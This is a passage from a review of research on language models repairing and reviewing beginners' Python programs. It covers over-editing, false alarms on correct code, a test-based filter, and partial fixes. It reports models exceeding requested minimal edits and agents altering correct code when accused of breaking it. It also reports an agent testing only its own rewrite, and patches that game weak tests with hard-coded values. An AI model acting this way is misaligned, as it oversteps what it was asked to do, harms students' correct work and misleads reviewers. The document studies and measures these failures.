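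The wording of the request may explain some of these additions, since "Complete my function" suggests that something is missing, while most of the programs had one or two wrong tokens.

#### Reasoning, model size and type of fault

Zhu and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning on the faults that both versions repaired. Reasoning slightly reduced excess edits for most models but slightly increased them for Claude Opus 4.7. Its effect on complexity varied more. It made the repairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 simpler and those of GPT-5.5 considerably more complex.

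Larger models did not reliably make smaller edits either. Zhu and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The pass rate generally rose with size, but the excess distance of the passing repairs also rose, from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The smallest models' averages cover only the few faults they repaired, so a low excess distance there does not show that they edit carefully.

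To compare types of fault, the researchers expanded the set to 2,000 faulty programs, five versions of each problem, and collected 10,000 repairs from five leading models. Faults in slices, expressions like `x[a:b]` that select part of a list, led to the most rewriting. The models repaired 87.4% of them, the highest rate among the types that Zhu and colleagues list, yet the average excess was 0.353. Wrong list positions came next (0.244), followed by reversed sort orders (0.239) and wrong comparison operators (0.210). Inverted conditions added the most complexity, 1.46 points on average. The difficulty of a fault does not explain how much the models rewrote, since they fixed slice faults so often. Off-by-one positions and conditions are also among the most common beginner mistakes, so a course should expect to see them in its students' programs.

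### What the extra code does

Over-editing varies widely between repairs, which averages don't show. Of the 10,000 repairs, 8,195 passed their tests. About a third of those (2,644) were no larger than the known repair, and another 1,432 exceeded it by at most 0.1, but 530 repairs had an excess of 0.5 or more. Zhu and colleagues sorted these 530 into five overlapping categories.

| What the repair does | Share of the 530 | Example |
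|---|---|---|
| Adds validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | Asked to correct one check on numeric data, GPT-5.5 also added code to accept several other input formats |
| Solves the task again in a different way | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
| Changes outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 saved a program's measurements as one array instead of one record per line |
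| Adds features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 added average lines, a legend and a grid to a plot |
| Adds backup resources | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 wrote a list of common words into the program in case the usual one was unavailable |

Repair C to `largest` would fall into three of these categories. It adds a check for an empty list, solves the task with `max(nums)`, and changes the result for an empty list from 0 to `None`. The exercise never supplies an empty list.

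Changed outputs are the most worrying of these, because the program behaves differently and the tests do not detect the change. The 34.7% is also the least certain of the main figures. GPT-5.5 both devised and assigned the categories, and when five models labelled the same sample of 500 repairs, they agreed well on the other four categories but only moderately on this one.

GPT-5.5 also wrote 213 of the 530 repairs, and it over-edited differently from the other four models. Based on the published shares, about 81% of its large repairs added checks, compared with 53% of theirs. The other models more often solved the task again, in 70% of their large repairs.

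Some large repairs are not over-edits. Zhu and colleagues inspected 100 large repairs by hand and found unnecessary changes in 82.3% of those with a clear verdict (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). Counting over-edits by excess distance alone would therefore overstate their number, probably by less than a quarter. The estimate rests on one person's judgment.

### Precision on the Precise Debugging Benchmark

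The programs in the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* contain faults that language models wrote. For each problem in BigCodeBench and in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, the benchmark's software picks a type of mistake and several lines that are safe to alter. A model then changes, inserts or deletes one line. If the program still passes its tests, the software discards it. The software then combines up to four of these faults in one program, at least three lines apart, so that fixing one should not affect another.

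This gave 7,589 faulty programs. The developers ran nine models on them and removed the 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine had repaired perfectly. The remaining 5,751 form PDB-Single. A second set, PDB-Wild, has 484 programs with faults that span several neighbouring lines. Almost half of these come from files in real software projects, and the longest file has 1,222 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the faults for the project files.

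The prompt asked the models to make minimal edits, so these results show how much over-editing remains after a request to avoid it.

| Set | Model | Passed all tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-Single | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| PDB-Single | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| PDB-Single | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| PDB-Single | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
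| PDB-Single | GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| PDB-Wild | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| PDB-Wild | Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| PDB-Wild | GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| PDB-Wild | GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 37.1% | 59.1% |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often, but their precision differed by 32 points. About three in five of the lines GPT-5.1-Codex changed earned no credit, even though the scoring allowed up to three lines for a one-line fault. Precision also falls when a model edits the right place but gets the fix wrong, so low precision is not always over-editing. But failed fixes can explain only a small part of the difference, because the two models failed about equally often.

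The filter that created PDB-Single lowered the scores because it removed the easy programs. On the full set of 7,589, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision was 50.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 78.1%, and the nine models ranked in the same order as on PDB-Single. On PDB-Wild, GPT-5.5 was far more precise than GPT-5.1-Codex but still 17 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, though GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about equally often.

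On 500 programs, the developers replaced the request for minimal edits with an open request to debug. Every model's precision fell, to under 60% even for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and under 20% for GPT-5.1-Codex. They also let models revise their answers up to three times, with and without the test results and error messages. More repairs passed, but precision stayed the same or dropped. Many course feedback systems work this way, asking the model again until the program passes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest precision of the systems that saw the test results, at only about 50%.

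The developers also inspected repairs that fixed every fault but contained extra edits. In 66.8% of these, the model had altered correct lines, for example by renaming variables or reordering statements. Another 13.7% were longer than necessary, 9.8% added a redundant check, and 7.8% were complete rewrites. In the remaining 1.9%, the extra edit fixed a real fault in the reference solution. Added checks were much rarer here than in Zhu and colleagues' 530 repairs, probably because those 530 are the most extreme cases and the models that produced them may not have been asked for small edits.

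Inserted faults may differ from natural ones, so the developers mixed 100 PDB programs with 100 from an older debugging benchmark and asked experienced Python programmers whether each fault had occurred naturally or came from a language model. The programmers were right 55% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. This shows that the faults look natural individually, but not that they resemble the faults in beginners' programs.

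### Over-editing of programs that people wrote

Neither benchmark contains students' work, and the measurements made on students' programs are older. *Generative AI for Programming Education* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest comparison with human tutors. It uses 25 faulty programs, 4 to 31 lines long, that users of the practice site GeeksforGeeks had submitted for five introductory Python exercises. ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5), GPT-4 and two experienced human tutors repaired each program. The prompt contained two requests to make as few changes as possible.

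| Who repaired the programs | Correct repairs | Average token edits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 68% | 43.0 |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 36.6 |
| Human tutors | 100% | 19.0 |

One exercise asked for the Fibonacci numbers up to N. The student's loop ran over `range(2, N + 1)` and stopped one number early for very small N. With N = 3, it produced 0, 1, 1, 2 and left out the 3. A tutor fixed the program with a single-token edit, changing `N + 1` to `N + 2`. GPT-4 also produced a correct program, but with 33 token edits.

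The tutors needed an average of 19 token edits per program, while the known repairs in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark average 1.6. Several of the 25 students had misunderstood the exercise or written a program that was too slow, and a one-token change would not have helped them. It is harder to say how much change is too much for such students, but GPT-4 still changed almost twice as much as the tutors did.

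In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025) used a larger set of student programs, 514 answers by first-year students at the University of Barcelona to five Python exam questions from 2022 to 2024. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo to judge each answer and correct it if it was wrong. Their prompt did not ask for small changes. On average, the corrected versions differed from the students' code by 44% to 77% of its characters, depending on the question and the model. Between 94% and 100% of GPT-4 Turbo's corrections passed the tests.

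These percentages are high, but there is no human baseline to compare them with. The two highest, 70% and 77%, come from a question that required students to use the sorted order of a list, and some of the answers may have needed a new algorithm. The averages also seem to include corrections to some answers that already passed the tests.

The closest recent evidence comes from Stoica and colleagues, who found that three OpenAI models tended to change more of competitive programmers' code than the programmers themselves had. In *WebCompass*, by contrast, models' repairs to web pages were close in size to human ones, apart from a minority of much larger patches. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that many repairs are small and a few are very large. No one has yet measured this for 2026 models on beginners' programs, so the size of the problem in today's classrooms can only be estimated.

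### Larger edits to another model's code

A model might also change more code when the style is unfamiliar. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with functions from open-source projects written in Rust. Five models each drafted their own versions of the functions from descriptions and surrounding code, without seeing the originals. If a draft did not compile or failed its tests, the model saw the original, but only to write a repair plan in words, and then rewrote its draft from that plan. The researchers kept the versions that passed the tests and overlapped with the original by no more than half. Every model then had to make the same change to every version, including its own. To compare edits across tasks, the researchers rescaled the size of each edit from 0, the smallest any of the five models made on that task, to 1, the largest.

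The four models with openly available weights made smaller edits to their own code than to other models' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, 7 of which were statistically significant. The largest gap was 0.14, for Qwen3.5 (0.24 on its own code and 0.38 on that of Olmo 3 7B). In one case, Olmo 3 7B made a requested change but also renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td`. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model, did not make smaller edits to its own code, and Zhong and colleagues leave the reason open.

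The analysis covers 549 tasks based on Qwen3.5's code but only 68 based on Olmo 3 7B's, because the models did not all succeed in writing the same functions. Some of the differences between the models could therefore come from the tasks.

To a language model, students' programs are at least as unfamiliar as another model's, with odd names, redundant variables and constructions that no professional would choose. Models seem likely to change such code more than their own. This is an inference, because Zhong and colleagues tested no student code, and their tasks were to make requested changes to working functions, not to repair faulty ones.

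### Explanations for over-editing

The best-supported explanation is the way companies train coding models. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn a reward. For code, the reward is usually for passing the tests, so repairs A and C earn the same. Ke and colleagues trained models this way in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing circuits, and found that the edits grew substantially as the repairs became more accurate. *PreciseCoder* (2026) similarly found that, for newer Qwen models, rewarding only passed tests raised the pass rate but did not restrain unnecessary edits. Training on examples of corrected programs also gives the model no explicit signal about which tokens to keep, as Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAFT*.

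These experiments used small open models. Rewards also cannot be the whole cause, because GPT-4 was already over-editing in 2023, before rewards based on tests became the dominant method. A reward for passing tests also does not explain why GPT-5.5's excess distance is four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. The companies may use different rewards, but outside researchers cannot check.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that some faults make the surrounding code look unreliable. A wrong slice or list position might be a one-token slip, or it might mean that the programmer never considered short lists. A model that assumes the second will add checks and restructure the function. Faults in slices and list positions lead to the most rewriting, even though models often fix them, which fits this explanation. But nobody has directly tested whether the ambiguity causes the rewriting.

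They also suggest that models treat a request to fix code as a request for robust code. Professional developers often welcome input checks and handling of missing data, so a model trained to please them would learn to add both. The evidence for this suggestion is stronger because it comes from changing the request. Adding one clause that asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and the excess fell in all 50 settings. So models can make smaller edits than they do by default. However, about two-thirds of the excess remained, and GPT-5.1-Codex scored below 40% precision on PDB-Single even though its prompt asked for minimal edits.

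Memorised solutions are a less likely cause of over-editing. A model that had seen a problem's reference solution in training might reproduce it instead of repairing the faulty program. PDB's developers tested this by having models reword the reference solutions before inserting faults. If the models were relying on memory, their repairs should have been less precise on the unfamiliar versions, but precision rose by about three points.

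Rewriting may be the easier task for a model. Stoica and colleagues found that their three models solved more of the competition problems when they wrote a program from scratch than when they repaired a faulty submission, even if that submission was close to the person's own fix. On Zhu and colleagues' problems, however, the request to preserve the code raised the pass rate by 2.3 points. The difference probably lies in the programs. A function with one altered token is a good starting point, whereas a failed competition entry may contain a mistaken idea that misleads the model, and students submit both kinds of program.

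## False alarms: correcting programs that are already right

Suppose a student submits `largest` with `best = nums[0]` as its second line. The program is right for every list the exercise allows, so the smallest correction is no edit, and any change is an over-correction. A model therefore has to decide whether a program needs an edit before deciding how large the edit should be.

The benchmarks for over-editing cannot test whether a model recognizes a correct program, because every program in them is faulty. A model that called every program faulty would not get a lower score for doing so. Ke and colleagues' ratio is undefined for a correct program, since the known repair changes no lines and the formula would divide by zero.

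### A request to fix a bug assumes that there is one

A prompt such as "find and fix the bug" leaves no room for the answer that there is no bug. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such wording on coding agents, models that can read files, run programs and edit code by themselves. They took 200 bug reports from open-source Python projects, applied the official fix to each project, and then gave an agent the outdated report. The agent should have left the program alone, but across five models, agents changed it in 35% to 65% of cases.

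For two of the models, the researchers also varied the instructions. The table shows how often each agent rightly made no change.

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue first, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce it first, then fix it, or abstain if there is nothing to fix | 80.5% | 88.5% |

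Telling the agents to check for the bug helped only when the prompt also named "no change" as an acceptable result. But that wording also made the agents too likely to leave code alone when it still needed work. On code where Gloaguen and colleagues had applied a wrong or incomplete fix instead of the official one, GPT-5.4 mini changed nothing in 93.6% of cases with this wording, up from 77.3%.

An outright accusation can do more damage. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents correct, finished work and then a message blaming that work for a later failure. The agents damaged the work in up to 60% of runs, depending on the model, and stronger models often did so after finding evidence that supported the work. The agents could not access the facts that would have refuted the accusation, which makes their task harder than judging a student's function that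 anyone can run.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

False alarms also occur when the prompt asks openly whether a program is correct. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this with more than 700 pairs of short Python programs from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each pair has one written requirement, one program that the collection labels correct and one faulty program. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1) judged each program without running it, under three prompts:

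- The verdict-only prompt asks whether the code meets the requirement, to be answered YES or NO.
- The explanation prompt also asks for a short reason.
- The full prompt asks for the verdict, then, if the answer is NO, for an explanation and a corrected program.

On average across models and collections, the models rejected 41.9% of correct programs under the verdict-only prompt, 51.0% when they also had to explain, and 60.7% under the full prompt. GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, its false alarms rose from 26.2% to 73.2%, while those of Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 25.6% to 34.1%. The share of faulty programs that the models accepted fell from 11.5% to 7.9% under the full prompt. Jin and Chen conclude that demanding an explanation and a fix makes models stricter but not more accurate.

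They sorted 4,190 explanations of false alarms by the main complaint. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. Another 14.1% added a requirement that the exercise did not contain, 13.2% claimed an error at a boundary, and 11.7% misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A model that objects to the missing empty-list check in the correct version of `largest` is adding a requirement.

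In all three prompts the model gives its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation cannot improve the verdict. GPT-4o sometimes gave the verdict NO and then explained that the program was fine. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested the effect of this order directly. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of correct and faulty circuit designs in Verilog. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. For three weaker models, asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. An instruction to trace the logic step by step did not help when the verdict came first, but it added to the gain when the reason came first. A majority vote over five answers from the same model did not help, because the answers were nearly always identical.

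### A replication with current models

In November 2026, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same programs and prompts but six newer models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the "Flash" versions of DeepSeek V4.1, Qwen 3.8, MiMo V2.6 and GLM 5.3. False alarms were far less common and became rarer still as Farrag corrected the benchmark.

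| Models and scoring | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited programs | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, labels checked against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

#### Errors in the benchmark

The audit turned up a basic mistake in the tests for MBPP, the largest of the three collections. They have this form, shown here for `largest`:

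```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([9, 4, 7]) == 9
```

An `assert` statement stops the program with an error if the comparison is false, but here it runs only if something calls `check`. The code that Jin and Chen released never called it, so every MBPP program that loaded "passed", including 252 faulty ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, no faulty program passed, and 26 of the 533 programs labelled correct failed.

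The 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 exercises, so each correct program counts about six times. Eight of those programs failed stronger tests, and together they counted 46 times. Models were right to reject these programs, but the original scoring counted a false alarm for each copy. Farrag set aside programs whose labels conflicted with the test results or could not be checked by testing, and added Java translations of the HumanEval exercises. The resulting set has 1,036 programs, 424 of them labelled correct.

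Even among those 424 programs, 79 gave a wrong result on some valid input. One exercise asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the "correct" program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not a multiple of 7. Farrag found the 79 by running the programs on further inputs and by examining every program that a model had rejected under the full prompt. That examination uncovered 39 of them, and in 29 of those 39 cases a model that rejected the program had correctly identified the defect.

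The rates in the bottom row of the table, which removes these programs, may be slightly too low. Farrag looked most closely at programs that models had rejected, so defective programs that every model accepted may still be counted as correct. The rates may also be too low for a beginners' course, because some of the 79 programs fail only at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for Java to store, and few teachers would mark a beginner down for that. If such programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% for the verdict alone and 8.7% under the full prompt.

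#### What survives of the original claim

On the audited programs, all six models still rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix, although the increase for GPT-6 Luna was barely distinguishable from zero. In both studies, the full prompt produced roughly one and a half times as many false alarms as the verdict-only prompt.

The average increase was 18.8 percentage points in the original experiment, but only 5.4 on the audited programs and 2.2 on the checked labels. Before the main run, Farrag had set five points as the smallest increase that would justify changing the prompt. The estimate for the audited programs is too close to that threshold to show whether a change is justified, and the estimate for the checked labels is clearly below it.

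Better labels explain only part of the drop, because the newer models rejected about a third as many correct programs as the older ones even under the original scoring. The models, their settings and the date all changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. Stronger models probably help, since under the full prompt Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the audited correct programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

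The full prompt also produces the explanations and fixes a course needs for feedback. When the six models rightly rejected a faulty program, their explanations identified the inserted fault 99.5% of the time, as judged by other models, and 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. A course could ask for only the verdict first and request an explanation only after a rejection, but Farrag notes that this two-step procedure is untested.

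### What the unneeded fixes did

A false alarm under the full prompt usually comes with a fix. Farrag ran the tests on 406 of these fixes, and 335 passed, 50 failed and 21 did not run, mostly because the model had changed the function's name or the type of its result. So 17.5% of the fixes broke a program that had passed its tests.

That figure understates the risk, since many of the 335 working fixes repaired real defects in mislabeled programs. Among the 121 fixes to programs that Farrag never found to be defective, 35 (28.9%) failed or did not run. The sample is small, and the true share could plausibly be from 14% to 44%. Even the fixes that passed would have students change programs that needed no change.

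### Showing the model test results

Running the program may do little to prevent false alarms. Farrag added a block to the full prompt that listed the examples printed in the requirement, with the expected and actual results for each. False alarms on the audited programs fell by 1.5 points to 14.4%, still above the 10.6% for a prompt that asked only for a verdict and included no results. On the checked labels, the change was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Adding the results changed 96 rejections of correct programs to acceptances, but also changed 57 acceptances to rejections.

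The small effect makes sense, because a program can pass a few examples and still fail on another input, and a model that predicts such a failure can still reject the program. Letting a model run code did not solve the problem either. OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed the HumanEval programs and rejected 18.2% of the correct ones, about twice the average of the six models without tools. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of these it first replaced the program with its own fix and then ran only the fix, so it did not test whether the submitted program had the fault.

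### The fix-guided filter

Jin and Chen proposed a filter that uses the model's own fix to check its verdict. It works as follows:

1. The filter starts only if the model rejects a program and supplies a fix.
2. A language model writes additional test inputs that fit the requirement.
3. The filter runs the submitted program and the fix on the existing tests and on the new inputs.
4. It compares the results and either keeps or reverses the rejection.

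| Submitted program | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs on the new inputs | Reverse the rejection |
| Passes | Fails | Reverse the rejection |
| Passes the existing tests | Passes them too, but gives different outputs on a new input | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Ask the model again, up to twice, showing it the failed tests, and otherwise keep the rejection |

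Suppose a model rejects the correct version of `largest` and proposes repair C. The two programs return the same number on every non-empty list, so the filter reverses the rejection. But if one of the new inputs is an empty list, which the exercise rules out, the student's program crashes while C returns `None`, and the filter keeps the false rejection. The new inputs therefore have to be ones the exercise allows.

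The filter can also confirm a fault that the course's tests miss. Suppose the only test list is [3, 7, 5]. The faulty `largest` skips the first number but still passes, because that number isn't the largest. If the model proposes repair A and the new inputs include [9, 4, 7], the faulty program returns 7 and the repaired one returns 9, so the filter keeps the rejection.

With the original five models, the filter cut average false alarms from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The filter helped less in the replication, where the six newer models produced 195 false alarms on the audited Python programs and it reversed 62 of them (31.8%). In 39 of the 62, the fix behaved exactly like the submitted program, and in 23 the fix failed where the program did not. The false-alarm rate on these programs fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the share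 of faulty programs accepted rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

The yield was low partly because many of the 195 were not false alarms. In 82 cases, the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs on some new input. Farrag checked these inputs against the requirements, which supported the fix in 57 cases and the "correct" program in 2. The filter reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs with no known defect.

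The filter worked as well with only the examples printed in the requirement as with the benchmark's hidden tests. Most reversals came from comparing the two programs with each other, which requires no expected outputs. The filter would therefore suit a course with few tests. When the outputs differ, the teacher also gets a specific input to check.

### When most submissions are correct

A low false-alarm rate can still mean that many of the rejections are wrong. If b is the share of submissions that are faulty, f the false-alarm rate and c the share of faulty programs that the model rejects, then

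```text
share of rejections that are false alarms = (1 − b)·f / ((1 − b)·f + b·c)
```

In a class with 100 submissions, 10 of them faulty, the model given the full prompt would reject 5.9% of the 90 correct programs (5.3) and 99.2% of the 10 faulty ones (9.9), based on the replication's checked rates. About one rejection in three (35%) would therefore go to a student whose program was right. When asked only for a verdict, the model would reject 3.3 correct programs and also 9.9 faulty ones, so asking for an explanation and a fix adds two false alarms per 100 submissions.

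The next table repeats the calculation with the other rates for the full prompt, and for a class with 30 faulty submissions.

| False-alarm rate used | Correct programs rejected, 10 faulty in 100 | Rejections that are false, 10 faulty | Rejections that are false, 30 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (checked labels) | 5.3 | 35% | 12% |
| 8.7% (numeric limits allowed) | 7.8 | 44% | 17% |
| 16.0% (audited programs) | 14.4 | 59% | 27% |
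| 60.7% (original five models) | 54.6 | 86% | 61% |

How often false alarms occur depends as much on the share of faulty submissions as on the model. Students who keep trying until their program works will submit many faulty solutions to a hard exercise but few to an easy one.

Courses can avoid most of these false alarms by running their tests first and asking a model only about programs that fail. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) describes a Python course that did this in autumn 2025. The prompts asked GPT-4o mini why the code was failing or for a test case that would make it fail. They assumed a fault, which was safe for submissions that had failed the instructors' tests, as long as those tests were sound. Even so, the reference solution also failed 24% of the test cases the model wrote, so showing them to students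 would have marked correct behaviour as wrong.

### From benchmark functions to students' programs

Like beginners' exercises, the benchmark functions are short and self-contained, and each comes with a written requirement. But experienced programmers wrote most of them, whereas a correct student program may be long-winded, with odd names and steps that do nothing. The collections have also been public for years, so models may have seen the correct versions in training.

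Such surface features do affect models' verdicts. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) altered programs without changing their behaviour. Longer variable names and comments asserting that the code was correct led models to accept more programs, while misleading descriptions of the task led them to reject more. If short or careless names have the opposite effect, the benchmark rates are too low for students' code, though nobody has shown this for the 2026 models.

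There is little direct evidence from students' programs. *Assessing Large Language Models for Automated Feedback Generation* (Silva and Costa, 2025) tested four older models on 45 Python programs that five students had submitted to introductory exercises. Of the 19 correct programs, GPT-4o rejected five, GPT-4o mini seven and GPT-4 Turbo four. Several of these rejections were on an exercise that asks for a simple sum, where the models wrongly claimed that the output had the wrong format. Of the 190 hints on faulty programs, 23 also described a problem that did not exist.

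The wording of the prompt also affects how models grade real students' work. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models mark code from a computer-vision exam that 570 students took. A short instruction to grade harshly, which included "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly", pushed 14 of 17 open models far from the human marks, and three gave almost every student zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 became stricter but remained usable. On a second exam, in machine learning, the same instruction improved seven of the open models, most of which had been too generous without it.

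The benchmarks may also overstate how many faults models catch. On the same circuit designs, Mahmud's twelve models missed 28 of 504 faults that had arisen naturally in code written by language models, but only 9 of 504 faults inserted by changing a single operator. False alarms were about equally common in both conditions. The class calculation's assumption that models catch 9.9 out of 10 faulty programs is therefore probably optimistic for students' own mistakes.

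## Under-correction: fixes that leave part of the fault in place

A model that rightly rejects a faulty program still has to find everything that is wrong with it. Under-correction can take four forms:

- The program has several faults, and the model fixes only some of them.
- The model patches a symptom, so one wrong output disappears while its cause remains.
- The edit is wrong but passes the tests because they are weak, as repair B does when no list is entirely negative.
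- The feedback deliberately covers a first step and leaves the rest to the student.

Holding something back on purpose is a teaching method. Missed faults, patched symptoms and fixes that rely on weak tests are failures.

### A program with two faults

Suppose the student who wrote `largest` also indented the last line too far:

```python
def largest(nums):
    best = 0
    for i in range(1, len(nums)):
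        if nums[i] > best:
            best = nums[i]
        return best
```

The function now returns at the end of the first pass through the loop, so it never checks any number after the second. The table shows its results before and after each possible fix.

| Change | [9, 4, 7] | [1, 2, 3] | [-5, -2, -9] | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Indentation only | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
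| Starting value only | 9 | 2 | -2 | 2 of 3 |
| Both | 9 | 3 | -2 | 3 of 3 |

Each single fix is a correct, one-line edit that removes one of the two faults, so each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Yet fixing the starting value passes twice as many tests as fixing the indentation. Adding two more lists, [2, 4, 6] and [1, 5, 8], reverses the order. Fixing the indentation then passes 3 of 5 tests, while fixing the starting value still passes only 2.

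This complicates the suggestion by Gao and colleagues that a repair for teaching need only make a few more tests pass, because which partial repair looks like progress depends on the tests. With some tests, a correct edit shows no progress at all. If a course tests only [9, 4, 7] and [-5, -2, -9], the student who corrects the indentation still passes neither test and may well undo the correct edit.

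### How many faults models fix

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* measures missed faults through recall. On PDB-Single, its harder set of one-line faults, the nine models' recall ranged from 66.5% for Grok Code Fast to 83.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the full set, which includes the easy programs, recall ranged from 73.2% to 87.5%. On PDB-Wild, where faults span several lines, Kimi K2.6 fixed 62.3% of the faults, but only 43.4% of its programs passed, the widest such gap in that set.

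Recall depends on the faults almost as much as on the model. Averaged over the models, it was 83.1% on faults written by GPT-5.1-Codex and 67.6% on faults written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Recall also fell as programs got longer and rose when models could revise their answers.

As the number of faults in a program grew from one to four, every model's pass rate fell. On the BigCodeBench tasks, which consist mostly of calls to software libraries, recall stayed within a 5% band. On the algorithmic tasks from LiveCodeBench, PDB's descriptions conflict on whether recall rose or fell. The main text links recall to the pass rate, which implies that it fell, but according to a caption in the appendix, it rose. The explanation given is that each fault is harder to fix in a program with several faults, which fits a fall in recall better than a rise.

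Even if a model's recall stays constant, it leaves more programs partly broken as the number of faults per program rises. If it fixed each fault with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, it would fully repair 80% of programs with one fault, 64% with two, 51% with three and 41% with four.

The benchmark's developers also inspected repairs that contained some correct edits but still failed the tests. They found three patterns:

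| What went wrong | Share of these repairs |
|---|---|
| Missed at least one fault, with no unnecessary edits | 31.4% |
| Missed at least one fault and made unnecessary or harmful edits | 29.4% |
| Fixed every original fault but introduced a new one | 39.2% |

About 61% of these repairs under-corrected, and nearly half of those also over-edited, so a model can rewrite a lot of code and still leave part of the fault in place.

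The recall figures are too low for models that rewrite heavily, because the scoring software does not count some of their working fixes. That is why GPT-5.1-Codex's recall on PDB-Single is lower than its pass rate.

### Patched symptoms

Suppose someone reports that the original `largest`, with its single fault, returns 0 for [-5, -2, -9]. A model could respond by adding two lines before the final `return`:

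```python
    if best == 0:
        return max(nums)
```

The function now returns -2 for that list, and it is correct for every list of negative numbers. It still returns 7 for [9, 4, 7], because `best` still starts at 0 and the loop skips the first number. Any test with that list would fail, but a model given only the reported failure has no evidence of this one.

The evidence on how often models leave part of a fault in place comes from professional software. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) tested GPT-5 and models from the Claude and DeepSeek families on general bugs. Bad repairs happened mainly because the model blamed the wrong part of the code or chose an unsuitable way to repair it. The models also had to name the tests that would trigger each bug. GPT-5 named exactly the right tests for 340 of 832 bugs, the DeepSeek model for 276 and the Claude model for 191. A model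 that does not know which inputs trigger a bug will find it hard to tell the cause from a symptom.

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) lists partial fixes as a common failure. In one example, a model corrected how a program wrote tables to a file but not how it read them back. In another, a GPT model's third attempt relied on hard-coded values, while the developers' fix accounted for the computer's platform. These failures may be less frequent in beginners' exercises, which usually fit on one screen, so the cause is rarely far from the symptom.

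### Fixes that pass only weak tests

Repair B overfits the test suite. The most extreme form of this in `largest` would be a line that returns 9 whenever the list is [9, 4, 7].

*ComPass* (2026), a paper on software for judging patches, defines the usual terms. A *plausible* patch passes the available tests. A *correct* patch also behaves as the developer's intended fix does. A plausible patch that is not correct is *overfitting*. Such patches are older than language models. In 2015, Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches from the repair tools of the time were wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces the term "overfitting patch" to Smith and colleagues, and notes that recent systems built on language models still produce such patches. It also criticises AI researchers for often relying on tests alone, whereas software engineers look at whether the patch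 is correct.

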